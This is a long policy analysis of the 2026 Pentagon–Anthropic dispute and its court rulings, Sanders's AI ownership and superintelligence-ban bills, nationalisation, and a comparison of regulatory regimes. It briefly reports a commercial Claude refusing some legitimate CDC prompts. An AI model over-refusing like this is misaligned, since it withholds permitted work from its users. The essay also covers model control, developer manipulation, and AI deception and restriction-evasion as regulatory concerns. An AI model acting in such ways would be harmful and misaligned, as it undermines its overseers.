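Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains most of the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also granted the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

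Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

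In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the mistrust. Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department the company had no objection to that use.

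Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

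### The threat to compel Anthropic

The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to demand reports from developers, also lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. This power probably would not have got Hegseth what he wanted. Under the act's regulations, a supplier can turn down a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Forcing the company to retrain Claude would have been harder still, because that is closer to ordering a new product than to buying an existing one. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the act gave him these powers.

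Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. Anthropic could to some extent be both, because depending on a supplier you don't trust is dangerous. But a government that really feared sabotage would hardly force the company to keep supplying it.

Amodei publicly refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both do business with the military and supply Anthropic's computing power, so if they had obeyed Hegseth literally, Anthropic could have lost much of the hardware that Claude runs on.

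### What a supply-chain designation does

The department made two formal designations on 3 March under two laws that Congress passed to protect government technology from tampering. Neither law lets officials stop a company from selling to the public, or bars contractors from using the company's products in work unrelated to the government.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
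|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | A broader list that includes manipulating a product to deny its function |
| What did the department use it for? | To exclude Anthropic from supplying national security systems | To exclude Claude from the department's supply chain |
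| Who reviewed it? | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which alone has that power |
| Result so far | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Both designations extend to subcontractors. A company that uses Claude in software it builds for the Pentagon has to replace Claude, even if the department never dealt with Anthropic directly. The department's chief information officer gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

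### What the other developers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. According to OpenAI, the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later secretary could not loosen the limits by rewriting a policy. The company also kept control of its safety filters and planned to run its models only in the cloud, not on weapons.

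After several days of criticism, Altman added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans and admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". That was too harsh if the filters work as OpenAI describes. But OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract, so outsiders cannot check how much the department conceded.

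xAI had already accepted all lawful uses for classified work. Google reportedly signed a similar deal in April, with wording that discouraged the same two uses but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. By May the department had also announced agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the military could do with AI in general, since its competitors were willing to take the work.

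### The California case

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco on 26 March, Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. Her order did not require the department to keep using Claude. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

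By Lin's final ruling on 27 August, the government had abandoned its most alarming claim, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, had made the claim in a four-page memo. But Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin noted that the department tests every new version and decides when to install it.

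She ruled for Anthropic on four main grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memo itself cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government damaged its reputation and barred it from federal work, and the government showed no emergency that justified the haste.
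- **The limits of section 3252.** The law is about covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, including a proper discussion of milder measures.
- **Arbitrary decision-making.** Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael wrote the supporting memo the following Monday. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

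Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, finding that the company had not proved it. She left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The Washington case

Lin was never asked to rule on the designation under the 2018 law, so her rulings left it in place. After the March injunction, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood. On 8 April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States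 Department of War*.

The same court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves by training each new version, and the department cannot use the same version forever.

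The majority also rejected Anthropic's other claims. It said the department's failure to give notice beforehand had done no harm, because Anthropic responded later and Hegseth rejected its objections in June. It also said the need to act quickly justified hearing the company afterwards. Katsas and Rao rejected the free speech claim because they found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

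Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words near it in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not meant to punish a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

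The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since the definitions differ, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Their accounts of the motive are harder to reconcile. The majority's account plausibly explains the exclusion, because a department that insists on a term will naturally drop a supplier that refuses it. It does not explain why Michael's memo dwelt on Anthropic's publicity, or why Trump also barred the company from non-military agencies.

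Katsas's point about training is the government's best technical argument, much stronger than the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off. A developer can train a model to refuse some tasks, and tests may not reveal every refusal. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But every developer trains its models, including those the department chose instead. If ordinary training can count as manipulation, the secretary has legal grounds to exclude almost any developer.

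### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold until the Washington court ruled. The parties have announced no settlement.

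For now, civilian agencies can buy Claude, and military contractors can use it in unrelated work, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems. The department's technology chief said in September that, without waiting for the courts, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to finish the move within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department would not have to return to Anthropic even if the company won completely in court.

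Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. By April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using the model.

### Why elected officials should decide

Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove Amodei. If existing law allows too much surveillance, elected representatives can change it. A company that sets stricter rules through its contracts is making public policy for everyone, even if its reasons are good.

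Private limits could also delay the military in an emergency. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under missile attack might not have time to call. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden uses, officers would also have to remember which model they could use for which task.

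Another executive might also set worse limits. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea. People who admire Amodei's judgement may not want Musk, who now controls a frontier AI developer, to have the same power over an American operation.

Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

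### Why a supplier may refuse

That concession covers most of what Anthropic wanted. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that refuses to sell its product for a particular use doesn't stop the government from using another company's product for that purpose or building its own.

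Developers also know things about their models that customers don't. Anthropic had concluded from its training and testing that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. An engineer who believes a part will fail has a good reason not to sell it for use in an aircraft, even if the buyer is the air force and the sale is legal.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it little. But the law permits more surveillance than his statement suggests. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing from data brokers without a warrant. No team of analysts could study such records for the whole population, but an AI system might combine them into a profile of nearly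 everyone. Amodei argued that lawmakers had not anticipated this when they wrote surveillance law.

The rules on weapons are even weaker. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the defense secretary can rewrite it. Government lawyers decide what counts as lawful, often in secret.

Elected officials should set the limits on what the military does, but they don't need every company's help, and a free country normally lets a supplier refuse. The government's case would be much stronger if only one developer had a model the country could not do without, since its refusal would then amount to a veto, but in February 2026 the department had several willing suppliers. The department's strongest interest was in learning early that Anthropic would refuse, and Anthropic had told it months before the deadline.

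Anthropic's position is weaker as protection for the public. A company can drop its limits whenever it needs the money, and those limits do nothing for a citizen whom the government monitors with another company's model. The EU's AI Act would not provide that protection either, because it excludes defence.

### Bills to settle the question

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would write both of Anthropic's limits into law by restricting the department's use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and for killing without human authorisation, and it would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said he was drafting similar legislation. A statute would apply regardless of which company supplied the model, and officials could no longer object that a company executive had made the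 rule.

An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, addresses the purchase of personal data more directly. It would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying information they would otherwise need a warrant or similar order to get. The House passed it in April 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The bill would need careful wording to cover military offices as well.

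Neither bill would stop a secretary from blacklisting a supplier that refused some other demand. Congress could prevent this by amending the 2018 law to require evidence of deliberate subversion, though Henderson already reads the law as requiring it.

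## Taking control from the companies: public shares, nationalisation and a ban

The FRONTIER Act and its rivals would leave frontier developers privately owned and let them keep building more capable models. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced two bills in 2026 that go much further. One would give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. The other would pause work on the most advanced models and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work. There is also a case for fully nationalising the developers.

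### Half of every large AI company

Sanders released the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Under the bill, any AI company with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). That threshold is less than half of California's revenue threshold, so the tax could apply to companies that have never trained a frontier model.

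Sen. Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so humanity should get the wealth it produces. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. The source of the cash is less clear, because OpenAI and Anthropic put their money into computing power, not dividends. The fund might have to sell shares to pay people, and each sale would reduce the public's voting power.

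Those votes would make the plan a transfer of control. A seven-member commission would cast them to block decisions that hurt the public and push for ones that help. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders also wants the public to have "equal representation on each company's board", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*.

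With half the votes, the commission could defeat a merger, for example, but it could not make a company hire more safety staff unless some private directors or shareholders agreed. Boards leave most product decisions to managers, so the public's directors could block a model's release only if the decision came to the board. At OpenAI, they would also have to fit into a structure in which the foundation appoints every director.

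The bill would require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate the two, so that the public gets a stake in the AI part. SpaceX would have to split xAI off again. The separation would be harder for Google, because its models run inside its search engine and office software.

### Whether the public's votes would restrain anyone

The commission's independence would depend on the president. In recent years the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss officials whom Congress meant to protect. A president who could replace the commissioners at will would control half the votes at every large AI company, including any that had criticised him. The administration's treatment of Anthropic after the company refused the Pentagon's terms suggests the danger is real.

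The dividend could also give voters a reason to oppose caution. Sanders's office cites Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the payment to help close a budget gap. Two years later Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising to restore it in full. A commissioner who wanted to delay a profitable model for six months might face similar anger from people expecting their $1,000.

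Norway, another of Sanders's precedents, has dealt with this by separating investment from control. Its fund exists to earn returns, so it may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company. The state controls Norway's main oil company, Equinor, through a separate 67% stake that it holds directly. Sanders's commission would have to use the same shares both to earn returns and to control the companies.

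Sanders's office also says that if AI companies fell in value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is only partly true. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value. Sanders's other bill could easily cause such a fall, because it would pause the work those valuations depend on.

### Smaller stakes, with fewer votes

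On 5 June President Trump described a possible government stake in AI companies as "a partnership with the American public" and said officials would consider the idea, Columbia Gorge News reported. He did not say how large the stakes might be or whether they would carry voting rights. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) called Sanders's bill a "supercharged version" of what members of the administration were already discussing. Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but the fund still did not exist when he made his 5 June remarks.

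His earlier deals show that a government can get much more control from a single share than from a large stake. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, worth several billion dollars, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel, it took one "golden share" in US Steel. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants early. Officials reportedly used it that September to stop US Steel from winding down work at a mill in Illinois.

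AI executives have offered the public less control than either deal. Sam Altman has called for a public wealth vehicle to spread the gains from AI, and Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could fund a universal basic income, according to Quartz (2026). Sanders described the approach of Trump and the executives as giving "5% of our profits back into the government". A share of profits would not give the public a vote in how a company is run, and a company that reinvests everything it earns may have no profits to share.

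| | What the public would get | Votes | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of the stock | Half | Half, as Sanders describes it |
| Trump's "partnership" | A stake of unstated size | Not specified | Not specified |
| The executives' approach, as Sanders describes it | 5% of profits | None | None |
| Intel deal (2025) | About 10% of the stock | Mostly tied to the board's position | None |
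| US Steel deal (2025) | One share, with no dividend | A veto over listed decisions | One |

A golden share in each frontier developer, with a veto over releases, would be a cheaper way to get the control Sanders wants, and it would give the government no financial reason to hurry releases. The veto would still need rules on when the president could use it, and with those rules it would closely resemble the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act.

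Sanders's bill had no cosponsors the day after its release and has not become law. Nobody has turned Trump's remarks or the executives' suggestions into binding terms.

### The case for nationalisation

Full nationalisation would have the government own and manage frontier AI. One argument for it is security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private laboratories could not protect their models from foreign spies, and that "no startup can handle superintelligence". He predicted that the American government would run some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through close arrangements with the companies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

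The other argument is that if a technology could take over much of the economy or overpower an army, its managers should answer to voters, and regulation can only make private managers do so indirectly. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens both arguments because OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, though it does not show that government managers would have noticed sooner.

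A president cannot take over the companies without authorisation from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled against him, by six votes to three, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could authorise one today, but the constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. Based on Sanders's figure of $7 trillion for half of the companies, all of them would cost about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year. OpenAI alone would cost around $1.4 trillion at its reported valuation.

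### What happened when the government owned the technology

Atomic energy is the closest American precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of all the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it. Companies such as General Electric ran many of the plants under contract, which let the government use private engineers without giving up ownership. The same arrangement could suit AI, since few leading researchers would accept a civil service salary.

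Public ownership kept nuclear weapons out of private hands but was less effective at keeping secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to both promote and regulate atomic energy, and critics complained for years that it put promotion first. Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974.

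People harmed by the programme struggled to hold anyone responsible. Fallout from bomb tests in Nevada drifted over towns in Utah, and in 1984 a federal judge found the government liable for several residents' cancers. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987, because the law protects the government from lawsuits over many of its policy choices. Congress did not set up a compensation scheme until 1990. A person injured by a private company's model does not face that legal barrier when suing the company.

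American railways are a more encouraging example. In December 1917, with wartime freight stuck in yards, Woodrow Wilson took control of most of them. His officials pooled the wagons, cut duplicate services and guaranteed the owners an income. The government lost more than $1 billion before it gave the railways back in March 1920. A takeover can therefore be temporary if Congress sets the terms of the return and the owners are still there to receive the property.

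AI differs from nuclear power and railways in ways that weaken the case for nationalisation. In 1946 the government already owned the nuclear industry, so it had no private owners to buy out. Unlike a railway, a model's weights can be copied, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Nationalising every American frontier developer would not affect those models or the Chinese companies that make many of them.

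### The danger of a single owner

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless opponents can show that serious harm is likely. Public ownership of frontier AI would be nearly the opposite policy. Developers now compete on price and quality, and a customer who dislikes one model's restrictions can buy another. A government monopoly would end that competition and might well fall behind foreign developers.

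Losing independent developers could matter more than losing speed. Anthropic was able to refuse in February to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it owned Claude. If the government had owned Claude, no company could have refused, and the public might never have learned of the request. Under nationalisation, the government would build the models, inspect them, choose their uses and largely decide whether anyone could sue over them.

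A national project could also alarm other countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would see an American Manhattan Project for AI as a bid for dominance, and might sabotage it. That risk exists with private developers too, but an openly military programme would make it worse.

A temporary takeover of one developer that had lost control of its models would be easier to defend than permanent ownership of the industry. Even then, ordering the developer to stop would usually be faster and far cheaper. Nationalisation is still discussed mostly in essays and advisory reports, and no bill to carry it out has advanced in Congress.

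### From a public statement to a bill

A ban would leave the companies in private hands but forbid them from developing superintelligence, which several of them are trying to build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for such a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

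Sanders first took an indirect approach, introducing a bill on 25 March 2026 to halt data centre construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's findings cite the 2025 statement. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, followed the bill with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers have a bill with a similar aim.

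### What the ban would cover

The Act defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work, or any system that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance.

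Even the narrower version sets a lower threshold than the 2025 statement, which described superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement would also allow superintelligence once its two conditions were met, while the Act's ban is permanent.

The Act goes on to prohibit systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe most of the six listed traits:

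- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed traits, including inside a company. The Act would therefore cover the internal tests that China's rules exempt and over which the EU's authority is disputed. The ban on possession could also apply to anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait.

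### The pause and the new department

The Act would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the same threshold as the EU's. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release. This is a stricter version of the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023.

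The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department, which would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Tying the end of the pause to staffing is risky. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because Republicans objected to the agency's design. A similar dispute over the AI department could keep the pause going for years without a vote to extend it.

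Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, so a developer whose own tests had shown a model deceiving people could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

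### Whether it would ban today's models

Reason's main objection is that the Act would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both traits listed in the Act. Reason also cites METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

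Casar replied to concerns about the Act's breadth by saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The Act would not pause a small model that reads X-rays. But his reply does not answer the objection about general-purpose models, because the ban on precursor traits is separate from the pause and, in the published descriptions, has no compute threshold.

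The department's duty to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests a less strict reading, in which developers could keep their models after removing the listed traits. This would be difficult in practice because a model that can automate AI research is largely one that programs and reasons well. Removing that trait would also remove much of what customers pay for.

By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win Republican support. The term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the Act, without a definition, so a narrower bill would need a better way to identify the practice. One option is to cap computing power for AI research, as in California's SB 27. Officials could measure computing power more easily than whether a model had "greatly" accelerated research.

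### Stopping alone

Supporters of the ban include some people who build the technology. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The case for acting early is strong if the worst outcome is irreversible, because a regulator could not learn from that mistake and try again.

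Daniel Castro (2026) of ITIF, a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical advances, productivity and lower costs for families. Those losses would be real, and people could die if a pause of several years delayed a treatment. But models below the threshold could still provide much of the benefit, and a shorter pause would do less harm.

Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, still wants one and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, the American lead could disappear within a year. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat without new American models to learn from, but probably not enough to make a unilateral ban safe for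 long.

Sanders agrees that the United States would need China's cooperation. He points to the 1987 nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty and let each other's inspectors watch. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, but would find it much harder to tell what the chips were computing. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

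The Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and the Democrats who take over in January could not pass it alone. Even some advocates of AI safety have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

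## What the cases share, where they differ, and how the arguments fare

Sanders and Casar want a federal department that could forbid a company from building a model. California can only fine a developer for breaking a plan the developer wrote. The other cases mostly fall between these two, and the table below applies the six questions of control to each case. A dash means the law, bill or arrangement leaves the answer roughly unchanged, so the decision usually stays with the company.

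| Case | Who owns it? | Who may build it? | Who may inspect it? | Who may stop it? | Who sets the permitted uses? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's structure (in force) | Foundation 26% and Microsoft about 27% at closing; staff and other investors the rest | – | The foundation's safety committee; California's attorney general can question senior staff | The safety committee | – | – |
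| US presidential orders and company promises (in force) | – | – | Government testers, if the developer agrees | Nobody, except through export controls | – | – |
| China's Measures (in force) | – | Anyone, but a public chatbot needs clearance | The CAC, before launch | The CAC | The CAC bans some content; providers set the rest | The provider |
| EU AI Act (in force) | – | – | The AI Office | The Commission | The Act bans a few uses; developers set the rest | The developer, through fines |
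| California's law (in force) and New York's (from January 2027) | – | – | Nobody; developers publish plans and report some accidents | Nobody | – | The developer, up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | – | – | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Nobody | States, once a model is on the market | The developer, up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | – | – | Licensed evaluators, at the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce | – | The developer, up to $1 million per violation per day |
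| Anthropic's draft bill | – | – | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | – | State duties to report incidents would end |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | – | – | The Pentagon tests each version it installs | The Pentagon, in its own systems | The contract; the Pentagon insists on "all lawful uses" | – |
| Sanders's wealth fund (bill) | The public would own half | – | – | The public's directors, if others vote with them | – | – |
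| Sanders and Casar's ban (bill) | – | Chartered companies; nobody could build superintelligence | A new federal department | The same department | – | Companies and individuals, with up to 20 years in prison |

China, the European Union, the United States and California now have working rules for frontier developers. All four receive some information about the models, though developers voluntarily provide most of what Washington gets. Only China and the EU have AI-specific legal powers to stop a model. When American officials wanted Fable 5 offline, they had to use an export law.

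American legislators have proposed many powers to stop a model but have enacted none. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained such a power, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to remove a similar one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026, likewise found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what the industry already did became law. Congress has been slower than the states. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

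A disclosure law is easier to pass because it costs developers little and doesn't require legislators to decide how much danger is acceptable. It could still be a first step if officials use what they learn to write a stronger law. California may be doing that now with AB 1, although the Hugging Face attack probably did more to change minds there than anything developers filed with the state.

Proposals in Congress have become much stronger since the summer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, which was an outline in November, now has a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet federal safety standards, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR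 Act would require official approval before a model's release, much as Altman proposed in 2023. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, and Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally joined it.

The column on permitted uses is nearly empty. Legislators have focused on preventing catastrophes and left developers and their largest customers to decide most of what a model may be used for.

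### One model, six sets of rules

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a closed model using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. A week before launch, an outside tester finds that the model can break into the control systems of water utilities without expert help. The company plans to offer the model as a chatbot worldwide, including in China.

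In China, the company cannot launch until the CAC accepts its filing, whatever the size of the model. A week before launch, it would probably already have that acceptance, which depends largely on how the chatbot answers politically sensitive questions. The Measures do not specifically require the company to report a finding about hacking, but officials could still delay the launch or suspend the service if they heard of it.

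Under **European Union** rules, the model is at thirty times the threshold for systemic risk, so the company should have notified the Commission long ago. The company must now reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but it does not need permission to release the model. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must also send the AI Office a report before release explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission could order safeguards or restrict the model, but a unit of about 36 people would struggle to do so within a week. The maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $60 million.

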